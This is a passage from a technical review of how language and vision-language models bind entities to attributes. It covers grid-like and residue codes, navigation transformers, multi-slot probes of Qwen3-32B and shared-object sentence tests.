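Models that take both images and text face a similar problem when a picture contains a red square and a blue circle. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that these models use an object's location in the picture as an index that doesn't depend on what the object is. It calls these indices position IDs and compares them to the binding vectors of text models.

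*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces information about the order of objects mainly to the vision encoder, the part that converts the image into vectors, with a weaker signal from the language model. The same mechanism operates in natural images, and amplifying these representations corrected some binding errors. Both papers support the idea of an index that is separate from content. Neither tests a second index for relations, and the two dimensions of a picture do not correspond to the grid's entity and relation axes.

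*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) contrasts a conjunctive code, in which every combination of colour and shape has its own representation, with a compositional code, in which a red square shares part of its representation with other red things and other squares. The internal vectors of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an image-and-text model from Alibaba, looked more compositional, because objects that shared only their colour or only their shape had moderately similar vectors. These overlaps drew the model's attention to the wrong objects and caused binding errors.

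An additive grid has the same kind of overlap. In the boot text, Brazil shares one of its indices with Japan, France, Canada, Jordan and Argentina. If the grid is additive, the model should wrongly give these five countries as the answer to the question about the radio's design more often than the six that share neither index. With twelve unrelated tags, there should be no such difference. Wrong answers in runs without any intervention could therefore be evidence about the code, although words shared with the question could also make the model favour the same five countries.

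### When a whole scene has only one vector

Some models have to fit everything about an input into one vector. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, turns a picture and a caption into one vector each and compares them. It is good at telling whether a picture contains something red or something square, but it often can't tell a red square next to a blue circle from a blue square next to a red circle. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) studies why.

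The researchers found that the vector for a scene is close to a sum of vectors for its objects. On one dataset, such sums accounted for 90 to 92 percent of the variance in CLIP's text vectors and 75 to 84 percent in its image vectors. The sums also accounted for 47 to 69 percent of the variance in vectors from untrained text encoders, so part of the fit does not depend on training. When the researchers subtracted one object's vector and added another's, the result behaved like the vector for the edited scene.

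CLIP's object vectors record which colours and shapes belong together, even though comparing a picture with a caption doesn't reveal this. After the researchers subtracted the average vectors for the colours and shapes in a text, a probe could identify these individual features only 6 percent of the time, but could still identify the objects 99 percent of the time.

Uselis and colleagues suggest that the rule for combining features into objects is too irregular for CLIP's image and text encoders to learn in the same way. To measure how irregular it is, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of features, then tested them on combinations that were not in the training data. The predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but the predicted image vectors contained the right objects in at most 20 percent of cases.

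The researchers then trained their own transformers of about 20 million weights on artificial scenes. These models could bind features in new combinations after seeing enough other combinations in training. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new ones rose from below chance to almost perfect as the share included in training grew from 30 to 40 percent.

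In the successful models, multiplying feature vectors predicted the scene vectors better than adding them. The reason is easy to see with small numbers. Let red be (1, 2), blue (2, 1), cube (3, 1) and sphere (1, 2):

| Scene | Sum of all four vectors | Sum of the products for each object |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | (7, 6) | (3, 2) + (2, 2) = (5, 4) |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (7, 6) | (6, 1) + (1, 4) = (7, 5) |

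Addition gives both scenes the same vector, while products, which multiply vectors entry by entry, give them different ones. Across about 500 models, the ones that bound new combinations correctly were also the ones that a formula with products described well. The best formula multiplied the features of both objects together, so these models did more than form a separate product for each object.

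This doesn't conflict with an additive grid in a language model, because the model has a separate activation for each country and doesn't have to combine them in one vector.

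## Grid cells in the brain and in transformers trained on navigation

A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places as an animal moves around. These places form a lattice across the floor, in which each point has six neighbours at the corners of a hexagon. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in the rodent entorhinal cortex, which is next to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, which typically fire in only one part of a room.

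The brain's grid cells share little except the name with the cells that Dai and colleagues found in language models. The two are still worth comparing, because brains may use grid cells for concepts as well as places, and transformers trained to navigate develop units that resemble grid cells.

Adding three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees gives a good approximation of a grid cell's firing:

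f(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

Here x is the animal's position on the floor, and each k sets the direction and wavelength of one wave. The sum reaches its maximum of 3 where all three waves peak together, and those points form the hexagonal lattice. One grid cell can't identify the animal's location, since the animal could be at any of these points. The lattices of nearby grid cells have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Researchers call such a group of cells a module, and other modules have wider or narrower spacing.

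### A six-fold signal in a space of birds

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen in small volumes of the brain, each of which contains a huge number of neurons. Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves (2020), in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, explain how grid cells might still leave a trace. Because neighbouring cells share the same three axes, their total activity should depend on whether a person moves along an axis or between two axes. The signal should then rise and fall six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle:

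signal = a + b·cos(6(θ − φ))

Here θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the grid, and b is the strength of the effect. Christian Doeller and colleagues estimated φ from half of their data on people moving through a virtual arena, then found the predicted rhythm in the other half. Rhythms of four or eight cycles were not significant.

*Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code* (Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens, 2016) looked for the same signal in a non-spatial setting, a two-dimensional space defined by the length of a bird's neck and the length of its legs. A change in the bird's shape is a movement through this space, and the ratio between the changes in the two lengths sets the direction. Participants learned to associate certain shapes with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change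 continuing for four more, and chose the symbol associated with the shape it would have reached.

The fMRI signal again rose and fell six times per circle, in regions that overlapped with those active during navigation. The grid's orientation was consistent between sessions, whether they were within an hour or more than a week apart. This consistency is important because the study's whole-brain map of the signal is unreliable by itself. According to the notes to that map (Constantinescu 2016, *Figure 2*), its statistics are probably biased, and the team used it only to choose regions. For the actual tests, the team compared the grid's orientation between scans.

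The evidence for grid-like codes in other abstract spaces is mixed. Kaya and colleagues recorded brain waves from 22 Italian speakers who listened to sounds gliding between vowels in 30 directions, and found no dominant symmetry. Their method and task differ too much from the bird study's to contradict it, but the result does count against the idea that the brain uses a hexagonal code for every two-dimensional space. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* describes its own evidence of grid-like activity in a space of social traits as "incomplete". *Mental navigation in the primate entorhinal cortex* (Neupane, Fiete and Jazayeri, 2024) offers more direct evidence. It reports periodic activity in single neurons of monkeys that were moving a joystick from one landmark to another without seeing the landmarks in between. That task had only one dimension,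 so it couldn't reveal a hexagonal lattice.

A grid-like signal may also be present without driving behaviour. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) rotated a set of target locations without warning. Participants adapted quickly, but the grid-like signal in their parietal cortex rotated later, so it probably didn't cause their first correct moves.

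### A transformer that navigates

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, trained a modified transformer to predict what it would observe next on a walk. One of their examples goes around a square. The coordinates here are added for illustration, since the model receives only the observations and moves:

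| Step | Position | Observation | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | cat | north |
| 2 | (0, 1) | dog | east |
| 3 | (1, 1) | frog | south |
| 4 | (1, 0) | pig | west |
| 5 | (0, 0) | ? | |

The answer is "cat", because the four moves cancel out. The model has never gone west from the pig, so it can't get the answer just by remembering earlier pairs of observations and moves. The researchers trained it on many maps with the same layout of neighbouring squares but with observations placed at random. Only what it learns about how moves combine is useful on the next map, because the animals are in different places there.

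Ordinary transformers number the tokens of a text from first to last. In the navigation transformer, the position encoding instead depends on the moves so far:

e_{t+1} = σ(e_t·W_a)

The encoding at step t is e_t, W_a is a matrix the model learns for each type of move a, and σ is a fixed function applied to each number. With suitable matrices, going north, east, south and west returns the encoding to its starting value. Neuroscientists call this kind of updating path integration.

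Attention then works as a memory. Leaving out some learned projections, the retrieved observation is

y_t = softmax(e_t·Eᵀ / √d)·X

The rows of E are the position encodings of earlier steps, the rows of X are the observations at those steps, and d is the length of an encoding. At step 5, the current encoding matches the one from step 1, so attention gives that step most of the weight and retrieves "cat". The position encodings alone determine the attention weights, which are then applied only to the observations. The lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues found in a language model have the same two parts, an address to match and a payload to fetch.

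The transformer is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. That model binds each observation x to a location g with Smolensky's tensor product, then adds all the products to a shared memory. Whittington and colleagues worked out what happens when the model searches this memory with a location g_t. Up to some weighting factors, one step of retrieval gives

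Σ_τ (g_t·g_τ) x_τ

This is a sum of past observations, weighted by how well their locations match the current location. Attention computes the same sum but applies a softmax to the weights. The two models retrieve in nearly the same way, although one stores products and the other keeps a position next to each observation. It may therefore be hard to tell from retrieval behaviour alone which of these codes a network uses.

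After training, the researchers plotted the activity of each position-encoding unit across the map. Some units resembled grid cells, and others resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes. The evidence is mainly example plots and a grid score that measures hexagonal symmetry. The examples include active units with any score above 0, while the usual threshold for a grid cell is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the number of examples is a poor guide to how many units would qualify.

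Each unit that resembled a place cell stands for one stored memory, and its activity is the attention weight that this memory receives. The unit is active when the current position matches the one where the model stored the memory, which is usually a single place. On a new map, these units became active in unrelated places, as many place cells do. Much of this follows from the design, because the model avoids storing the same observation at the same position twice and the softmax suppresses poor matches. The grid-like units are more surprising because nothing in the design requires a hexagonal pattern.

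Whittington and colleagues base their comparison with the brain on the mathematical relationship between their transformer and the hippocampal model, not on these similarities. They suggest that position encodings for language could reflect grammar as theirs reflect space, but they did not train a model on text.

### Positions as remainders

A set of repeating codes can identify a place uniquely if the codes repeat at different intervals. Suppose that one module repeats every 3 steps along a corridor and another every 5. Each then records only the remainder after dividing the position by 3 or 5:

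| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Remainder after division by 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

One remainder alone doesn't identify a position, but each pair of remainders occurs only once among positions 0 to 14. Moving four steps forward from position 7 adds 4 to both remainders, which changes (1, 2) to (5, 6). Reducing these modulo 3 and 5 gives (2, 1), the pair for position 11. Each module can update its remainder without using the other's.

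The savings grow quickly with more modules. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of position 20, which has the remainders 2, 0 and 6 for the intervals 3, 5 and 7. These intervals distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 positions with only 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 different remainders. Earlier work had proposed that grid cells work like a number system, including *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system*, which argues that place cells alone would be too inefficient to cover large areas in detail.

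Kymn and colleagues turn each remainder into a long vector of angles, then bind the vectors by multiplying them entry by entry, which adds the angles. For example, one entry might turn by 120 degrees per step in the first module and by 72 degrees in the second. At position 7, the angles are 840 and 504 degrees, or 120 and 144 after removing full turns, so the bound entry has an angle of 264 degrees. The bound entry turns by 192 degrees per step and first returns to its starting angle after 15 steps. It therefore distinguishes all 15 positions, even though its parts repeat every 3 and 5 steps.

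*Binding in hippocampal-entorhinal circuits enables compositionality in cognitive maps* (Kymn, Mazelet and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme as a model of the brain. The vectors for the remainders correspond to modules of grid cells, and their product corresponds to place cells. To recover the parts from the product, a network estimates each module's vector by dividing the product by its current estimates for the other modules and moving the result toward the nearest valid pattern. It repeats these steps to improve the estimates. In two dimensions, the model uses three axes instead of two, as in a triangular lattice, which gives its units hexagonal firing patterns. The same multiplication can bind a position to a context, such as a particular room. The researchers built the model to use this code, so its results show that such a code would work, not that the brain uses it.

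### Comparing the codes

The cell grid in language models differs from all three on most of the points where a comparison is possible:

| | Grid cells in the brain | Navigation transformer | Residue model | Cell grid in language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the pattern appears** | Single neurons | Single units of the position encoding | Single units and whole vectors | A subspace of whole activations |
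| **Does it repeat?** | Yes | Yes, in grid-like units | Yes, within each module | No sign of it |
| **What a step means** | Distance in a direction | A move on a map | Distance in a direction | The next entity or relation, with some influence of meaning |
| **Origin** | Brains of animals that move around | Training on walks | Design by researchers | Training on text |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is where the grid lies. A grid cell's lattice is the set of places in the outside world where one neuron fires, whereas the language model's grid of cells lies in its activation space. Finding a grid in activation space gives no reason to expect single units that fire in a lattice pattern. To look for such units, a researcher would have to plot the activity of single units across many entities and relations. The 12 cells tested so far are too few for a repeating pattern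 to show up clearly.

A linear probe can also miss repetition when the grid is small. Suppose the model encoded the relation index as a position on a circle, with the code repeating after ten relations. Four neighbouring relations would lie on an arc of this circle, and a linear probe that reads one suitable direction would predict their indices with an R² of 0.998. The probe could therefore barely distinguish this repeating code from a straight one.

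Errors in longer lists could help distinguish a residue code from other codes. In a residue code, a small error in one module can cause a large jump in position. In the residue example, position 7 has remainders 1 and 2. If the second remainder is off by one, the code becomes (1, 3), which is position 13. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that in lists of 20 groups, wrong answers came mostly from neighbouring groups. This counts against a residue code for order of mention, at least one in which modules make independent errors.

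The two kinds of grid are similar in a limited way. In both, two coordinates can specify a location, and a system can look up what belongs there without the coordinates encoding that content. This similarity doesn't show that language models contain grid cells, that their code is hexagonal, or that they bind words with the machinery animals use to navigate. Evidence for one kind of grid also doesn't make the other more likely.

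### Ordered geometry from word statistics

Even a real resemblance in geometry could have a simple cause. Mok and Love (2019), in *A non-spatial account of place and grid cells based on clustering models*, found that a general learning algorithm that clusters its inputs, with no special mechanism for navigation, produces grid-like patterns in navigation tasks because the inputs are spread fairly evenly over space.

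*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces some ordered geometry in language models to how often words occur together. The clearest case is the months of the year. In Wikipedia, the rate at which two months occur together, adjusted for how common each month is, depends mainly on the time between them. January and March therefore have about the same adjusted rate as June and August, and moving every month forward by one barely changes the table of these rates.

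Word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, capture the main patterns in such a table. For a table with this symmetry, those patterns are waves, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the two strongest place month j at

w_j = a·(cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12))

The theory predicts that the months form a circle, with 30 degrees between neighbouring months. It predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around, and patterns that vary slowly across the map for US states. The researchers found all three in word embeddings and inside large language models.

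The circle of months remained even when all co-occurrences of two months were removed from the statistics. Other words also follow the seasons, such as "ski" for winter and "beach" for summer, and these are enough to put the months in order. Adding number words instead of these seasonal words did not restore the circle.

Karkada and colleagues note that a few waves can also produce the firing pattern of a grid cell, and argue that a network would develop such patterns just from learning to predict an animal's next position. They did not test this prediction on animals' trajectories, but it fits what the navigation transformer learned.

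Their theory does not extend directly to binding. It gives "Brazil" a single vector based on its use throughout the training data, but in the boot text "Brazil" needs the index (2, 2) in one story and perhaps (3, 1) in the next. Dai and colleagues assigned the countries at random, so the model has to compute the right cell from the story and can't get it from general facts about which words occur together. The indices are clearest in the middle layers, which is consistent with this. Karkada and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover how models adapt to context. In one of their examples, a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, and the months form a better circle as the activations pass through the layers.

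Word statistics could still explain part of the relation axis. "Manufactured" and "designed" occur in similar contexts, so their embeddings are probably similar before the model reads any story. If attention copies some of that information to the countries, that would help explain why Dai and colleagues found attributes with similar relations close together. Word statistics would not explain the entity axis, because the products change from story to story.

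A similar symmetry might also shape the code for order, if the relationship between two mentions in text depends on the distance between them and not on their position in the document. Karkada and colleagues don't show this, but their result for historical years suggests what to look for. On an open sequence, the strongest wave rises steadily from one end to the other, while the second is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse. A single sequence would then curve through two PCA directions, which could look like two independent axes in a plot. Researchers could check for this in long lists with only one relation, where any second direction that depends on order must come from the entity index itself.

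## Two entities represented on one token

In the boot text, each country belongs to one product under one relation, so the token at a country needs only one address. But in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" belongs to two people under two different relations. In *Slot Machines*, an April 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether a language model can hold information about two entities on one token, and what it can do with that information.

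### A probe with several slots

The researchers created 10,000 prompts in which a user lists eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patient, brave or organised, and four sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply the trait. For example, one character is bad at poker because their face gives everything away. Most experiments used Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model from Alibaba. The researchers recorded its activations at layer 45, at the full stop of each character's four sentences, which gives 32 activations per prompt.

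An ordinary linear probe has one set of weights for each trait. It would miss part of the information if the model encoded "tall" along one direction while the text describes Alice and along another once the text has moved on to Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe. It contains K linear classifiers, called slots, which all characters share. Each character also has a router, which determines how much weight each slot gets at a given token. For an activation h, a character e and a slot k, the probe computes

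α_e = softmax(R_eᵀ·h)

z_k = W_kᵀ·h

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_e,k · z_k)

Here z_k contains slot k's scores for the 15 traits, α_e contains the router's weights, which add up to 1, and p_e is the predicted probability of each trait for character e.

In a made-up example, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, and the activation comes from a token about Bob. Slot 1 gives "cool" a score of 6 and "tall" a score of 0, while slot 2 gives "cool" 0 and "tall" 6. If Bob's router puts 95 percent of its weight on slot 1 and 5 percent on slot 2, Bob's scores are 5.7 for "cool" and 0.3 for "tall". If Alice's router puts 95 percent on slot 2 and 5 percent on slot 1, her scores are 0.3 for "cool" and 5.7 for "tall". The probe then reads both traits correctly from a single activation.

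The training does not specify what each slot is for. At every full stop, the probe has to predict the trait of every character introduced so far, which makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions per prompt. Bogdan and Lindsey trained it on 80 percent of the prompts and tested it on the rest.

### The current and the prior entity

The probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly while the text was describing that character. It was also accurate for the previous character but much less accurate for earlier ones, except for the first character in the list, whose trait it could still identify late in the text.

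The routers consistently assigned one slot to the character being described and another to the character described immediately before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. Bob's trait is in the current-entity slot during his own description and in the prior-entity slot during Carol's.

The overall accuracy shows how much each additional slot contributes:

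| Slots in the probe | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% | 44.1% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 54.2% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 50.3% | 51.0% |

These figures look low because most of the 144 predictions concern characters from further back. A probe that always identified the current character and guessed for all the others would score about 27 percent. One that also identified the previous character would score about 46 percent. Both values are close to the measured accuracies for one and two slots. They are calculated from the counts and do not appear in the paper.

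Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate probe for every combination of character and token position. Overall accuracy was lower, at 50.3 percent, but the pattern was the same, so it doesn't depend on the routers. Splitting the data by prompt doesn't prevent the same description from appearing in both the training and test sets. If descriptions recur, the probe may partly detect particular texts instead of traits. Even then, the activation would have to contain information about the previous character.

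The probe's weights for the two main slots had a correlation of only 0.11, so it reads the slots from nearly orthogonal directions. The researchers also calculated the similarity between every pair of traits within each slot, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The result was 0.34, which they take to mean that the prior-entity slot is not simply a rotated copy of the current-entity slot. This second result is less convincing because they had chosen the 15 traits to be distinct in meaning, so there may be few real similarities for the two slots to share.

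### Conversations between a user and an assistant

The same two slots appeared in another set of prompts, in which the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. The slots are not tied to particular speakers, since during the assistant's turn the prior-entity slot holds the character the user has just described, and during the user's next turn it holds the assistant's character.

With five slots, the probe also found a slot for earlier characters described by the same speaker as the current character. This structure is less stable: it differed between the Qwen and Llama models, the small Qwen3-0.6B had only the two main slots, and the slots were no longer cleanly divided when a turn described several characters.

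Characters described by the user remained readable for slightly longer than those described by the assistant. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training a model to respond to users may cause this. When the user and the assistant described themselves instead of invented characters, the results hardly changed.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied the emotions of the two speakers in a dialogue independently and computed vectors for 171 emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. The results were much the same whichever speaker was the assistant, and when the dialogue was between two people with generic names.

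In that study, the similarities between emotions were much the same in both sets of vectors, unlike the similarities between traits in the two slots. The study had far more structure to compare, with 171 emotions, many of them near-synonyms. Both papers support the separation between current and other, but they are not fully independent because Jack Lindsey co-wrote both.

### Who came after Alice?

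To test whether the model uses these slots, Bogdan and Lindsey ran four interventions, each on 200 prompts. These prompts describe each character in one short sentence: Zed is strong, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, David is brave and Elaine is organised.

In one experiment, the question is who came after Alice, and the answer is Bob. A second version of each list swaps Alice and Carol, so that David comes after Alice. The researchers patched the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second version into the first. Those two sentences have the same wording and position in both versions, and only the characters before them differ.

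The patch shifted the logits from Bob toward David. The model must therefore use information about Alice stored on the next character's tokens. Patching only the keys (the vectors that attention matches against a query) had a larger effect than patching only the values (the vectors it copies). One would expect this if attention finds Bob through a record that Alice came just before him.

An order index alone would not produce this result. If the model looked up that Alice is the second character, added one, and retrieved the third, it would still answer Bob, because Bob is still third after the patch.

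### Detecting opposite traits

The next question is whether any neighbouring characters in the list have opposite traits. Patching is unsuitable here because, if a second version made Alice uncool, the activation at Bob's "cool" might already encode that the two traits conflict, and the patch would copy that information along with Alice's trait.

The researchers steered instead. From 1,000 lists with random traits, they calculated v(x), the average activation at a character's trait word when the previous character has trait x. To create a conflict between Alice and Bob, they added

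Δ = 0.1 · (v(uncool) − v(tall))

to the activation at "cool". This should make the previous character look uncool instead of tall. The factor of 0.1 is small because they steered at every layer and the shifts add up. With stronger steering, the model lost track of Bob's own trait and reported it as unknown.

Adding Δ to the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to report one. Steering the keys and values at the same token had no such effect. The MLPs at Bob's token therefore seem to compare the two traits before the model reaches any later question about them.

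Adding and subtracting the vector for Alice's trait at her own token both made "yes" more likely, so that effect probably came from disrupting the model.

### Readable but unused

The other two interventions concern plain facts about one character. In the first, the question is whether anyone in the list is tall. No one is tall in the original list, but Alice is tall in the second version. Patching in Alice's sentence from the second version made the model more likely to answer "yes". Patching in Bob's sentence, which carries the copy of Alice's trait, had almost no effect.

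In the second, the model has to name the tall character. Alice and Carol swap traits between the two versions, so the answer changes from Alice to Carol. Patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the model's answer to Carol, but patching the sentences after those did not. In a further test, reported only in a footnote, steering along prior-entity directions had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list.

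For such questions, the model apparently looks back to the character's own tokens, much like the lookbacks Prakash and colleagues describe. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* also found that models gather the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear.

The claim that the copy goes unused has two limits. The patches left Alice's own sentence in place, so they can't show whether the model would use the copy if the original were missing. Also, Bogdan and Lindsey measured how well a probe can read the copy in four-sentence descriptions, but the interventions used four-token sentences. The copy of a trait may be weaker in such short sentences, although the steering experiment suggests that the model can respond to a copy in them.

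### One object for two verbs

A model can answer most questions without the copy, because the original is still available. To find sentences that require the copy, Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then has to complete a statement such as "Bob is the one who prepares", where the right word is "drinks".

Linguists call this construction right node raising. As *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) explains with a similar sentence, both clauses have a gap where the object should be, and the shared phrase at the end fills both. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* describes an analysis by the linguist Mark Steedman in which the two clauses first combine into one function of the missing object:

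λx.(Alice prepares x & Bob consumes x)

Applying it to "food" uses the object twice and gives both facts.

A transformer reads "Alice prepares" before it reaches "food", so it can't store the object at either of those words. It has to record both facts at "food" or later, for instance at the full stop. The two sentences also contain the same names and verbs, so it isn't enough to record which words came before each object.

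The researchers wrote 100 pairs of sentences and asked four questions about each pair, for a total of 400 prompts. Guessing between the two objects would give 50 percent accuracy. A model that recorded only one of the two facts at each object and guessed the rest would reach 75 percent, so a score has to be higher than that to count as success.

| Performance on the shared-object sentences | Models |
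|---|---|
| Barely above chance | Qwen3-32B |
| Frequent errors | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| Most consistently right | Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did worse than the newest model from the same company. NVIDIA gives GLM-4.7's release date as 22 December 2025, so at least part of the test took place between then and April 2026. The test doesn't cover models released later in 2026.

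Two controls suggest that the shared object causes the difficulty. When each fact had its own sentence, most models were nearly perfect. When the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", they also did much better. In that order, a model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

The construction is also rarer than either control, and "Alice prepares" can be a complete clause without an object. Some models may therefore fail because they misread the sentence, rather than because one token can't represent both entities. Bogdan and Lindsey measured only the models' answers here, so they can't distinguish these explanations. They also excluded answers that named neither object, which removed up to 21 percent of a model's prompts.

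The test required an immediate answer. A model that can reason in writing first often rewrites the sentence as two separate facts, which avoids the problem.

It is unknown how the frontier models succeed. They might give each pair of person and verb its own vector, so that two vectors can share a token. They might keep the pairs apart by putting each in a separate slot. Or they might store one fact at "food" and the other at the full stop, in which case no token would carry two bindings.

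### How slots could fit with a grid of cells

Neither Bogdan and Lindsey nor Dai and colleagues looked for both codes in the same texts, so what follows is inference. The entity index in the cell grid numbers entities from the start of the text, and the radio is entity 2 wherever it comes up. An entity's slot, however, can change from one token to the next. The radio is the current entity at "Brazil" and the prior entity at "Sweden", where the chair is the current entity.

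The codes are compatible if the slot determines where in the activation the information lies and the index is part of what it contains. In the boot text, the two slots would then hold these entity indices:

| Token | Current-entity slot | Prior-entity slot |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Jordan, Turkey, India | 1 | empty |
| Japan, Brazil, France, Canada | 2 | 1 |
| Sweden, Argentina, Australia, Spain | 3 | 2 |

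The multi-slot probe itself gives some support for this. Carol's router can select the current-entity slot only during her description if it can detect from the activation that the text has reached the fourth character. The activations must therefore contain some information about absolute order in addition to the slots. However, every description has four sentences, so this information could be the number of sentences so far rather than an index of characters.

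As the table shows, the prior index in the ordinary boot text is always one less than the current index, so PLS could partly recover the entity index from the prior-entity slot. Steering along the part PLS takes from this slot might then do nothing, because the model doesn't use the slot to answer factual questions.

The stories that leave a product and return to it suggest that the grid lies mainly in the current-entity slot. When the text returns to the window after the keyboard, the current index is 1, but the prior index should be 3. A projection that relied on the prior-entity slot would fail at this point, yet projections transfer well between these stories and the originals. This inference assumes that the prior-entity slot follows the latest product even when the text returns to an old one. Bogdan and Lindsey did not test that assumption, since they described each character only once.

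The slots were also measured about 70 percent of the way through the network (layer 45 of 64), whereas the grid was clearest between about 30 and 60 percent. The slots may be a later rearrangement of the same information.

The shared-object sentences are a harder case for an additive grid. Let Alice and Bob be entities 1 and 2, and "prepares" and "consumes" relations 1 and 2. If a token that carries two bindings simply holds the sum of their cells, the coordinates are:

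- food: (1, 1) + (2, 2) = (3, 3)
- drinks: (2, 1) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)

In any additive grid, the two objects get the same address, because both sums contain the same two entity parts and the same two relation parts. The model therefore cannot use the address to tell the objects apart. Twelve unrelated tags would avoid this problem, as would a grid with separate slots, where "Alice prepares" could go into the prior-entity slot and "Bob consumes" into the current-entity slot.

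If the model had separate slots but could answer only from the current one, it would answer questions about the second clause of each sentence correctly, guess about the first, and score about 75 percent. Qwen3-32B scored barely above 50 percent, which fits the additive sum better. Accuracy on each of the four questions would distinguish the two explanations more clearly, since a model with separate slots should answer well about "consumes" and guess about "prepares", while a model that uses the sum should guess about both. Bogdan and Lindsey found clear differences between the questions, but a preference for one of the objects could also explain them.

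## What kind of training data produces binding codes

Pretrained language models learn from such a broad mixture of text that it is hard to tell which part led to a binding code. Researchers can study this by training small networks from scratch on artificial tasks and varying the data. Melody Li and Taylor Webb did so in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, with one task about abstract patterns and another about binding. They conclude that diverse data, rather than architecture, are the main cause.

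### Swapping one pattern for another

In the first task, the network receives one complete example of a pattern and the start of a second example. If the first example is "cup tree cup", the pattern is ABA, and "lamp fish" should continue with "lamp". If it is "cup tree tree", the pattern is ABB, and the answer is "fish". The actual tokens are arbitrary and change with every prompt.

The third token of the example determines the pattern. Li and Webb averaged the activations there over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. In new ABA prompts, they then exchanged one average for the other at every layer:

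h\* = h − m(ABA) + m(ABB)

The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other pattern requires. A high rate means that the network uses a representation of the pattern that is much the same whatever the tokens are.

The networks were transformers of the same design as GPT-2 Small, with about 90 million weights. The flip rate depended strongly on the training data:

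| What varied in the training data | Least diverse | Most diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples: 200, or at least 100,000 | near 0% | 100% |
| Vocabulary: 50 tokens, or at least 500 | 0% | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens: 2 or 10 | 5% | 95% |
| Tokens tied to one role: all or none | near 0% | 98% |

As expected, networks trained on very few examples (first row) memorised them and failed on new prompts. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens (second row) solved new prompts, yet their flip rate was only 5 percent.

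Repetition may explain this. 50 tokens allow only 50 × 49 × 2 = 4,900 possible examples of a pattern, so each appears about 400 times in two million training prompts. A network could learn them one by one. With 500 tokens, each appears about four times, and with 10,000 tokens, most never appear at all. These counts are calculated from the task and do not appear in the paper.

The effect of the number of patterns is less certain because their length also changed. The ten patterns are five tokens long, such as ABCBA, while the original two are three tokens long.

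A token tied to a role appears only as A or only as B during training. If all tokens are tied, the network can recognise the pattern by checking which kind of token comes third. Li and Webb then tested networks on prompts with the roles reversed. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when all their tokens had been tied, whereas networks with larger vocabularies passed. The flip rates for tied tokens were measured on these prompts, so a rate near 0 may be partly because the network couldn't handle them even without an intervention.

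Most of the rates also come from the point in training when the network first reached 95 percent accuracy. With vocabularies of 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate rose sharply after much longer training, so diversity affects how soon the code appears as well as whether it appears.

### Which pair the question is about

The binding task also uses five tokens: two entities, each followed by its attribute, and then one of the entities again. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the correct output is "tall". The actual entities and attributes are arbitrary tokens in new pairings, so the network can't learn the answer in advance.

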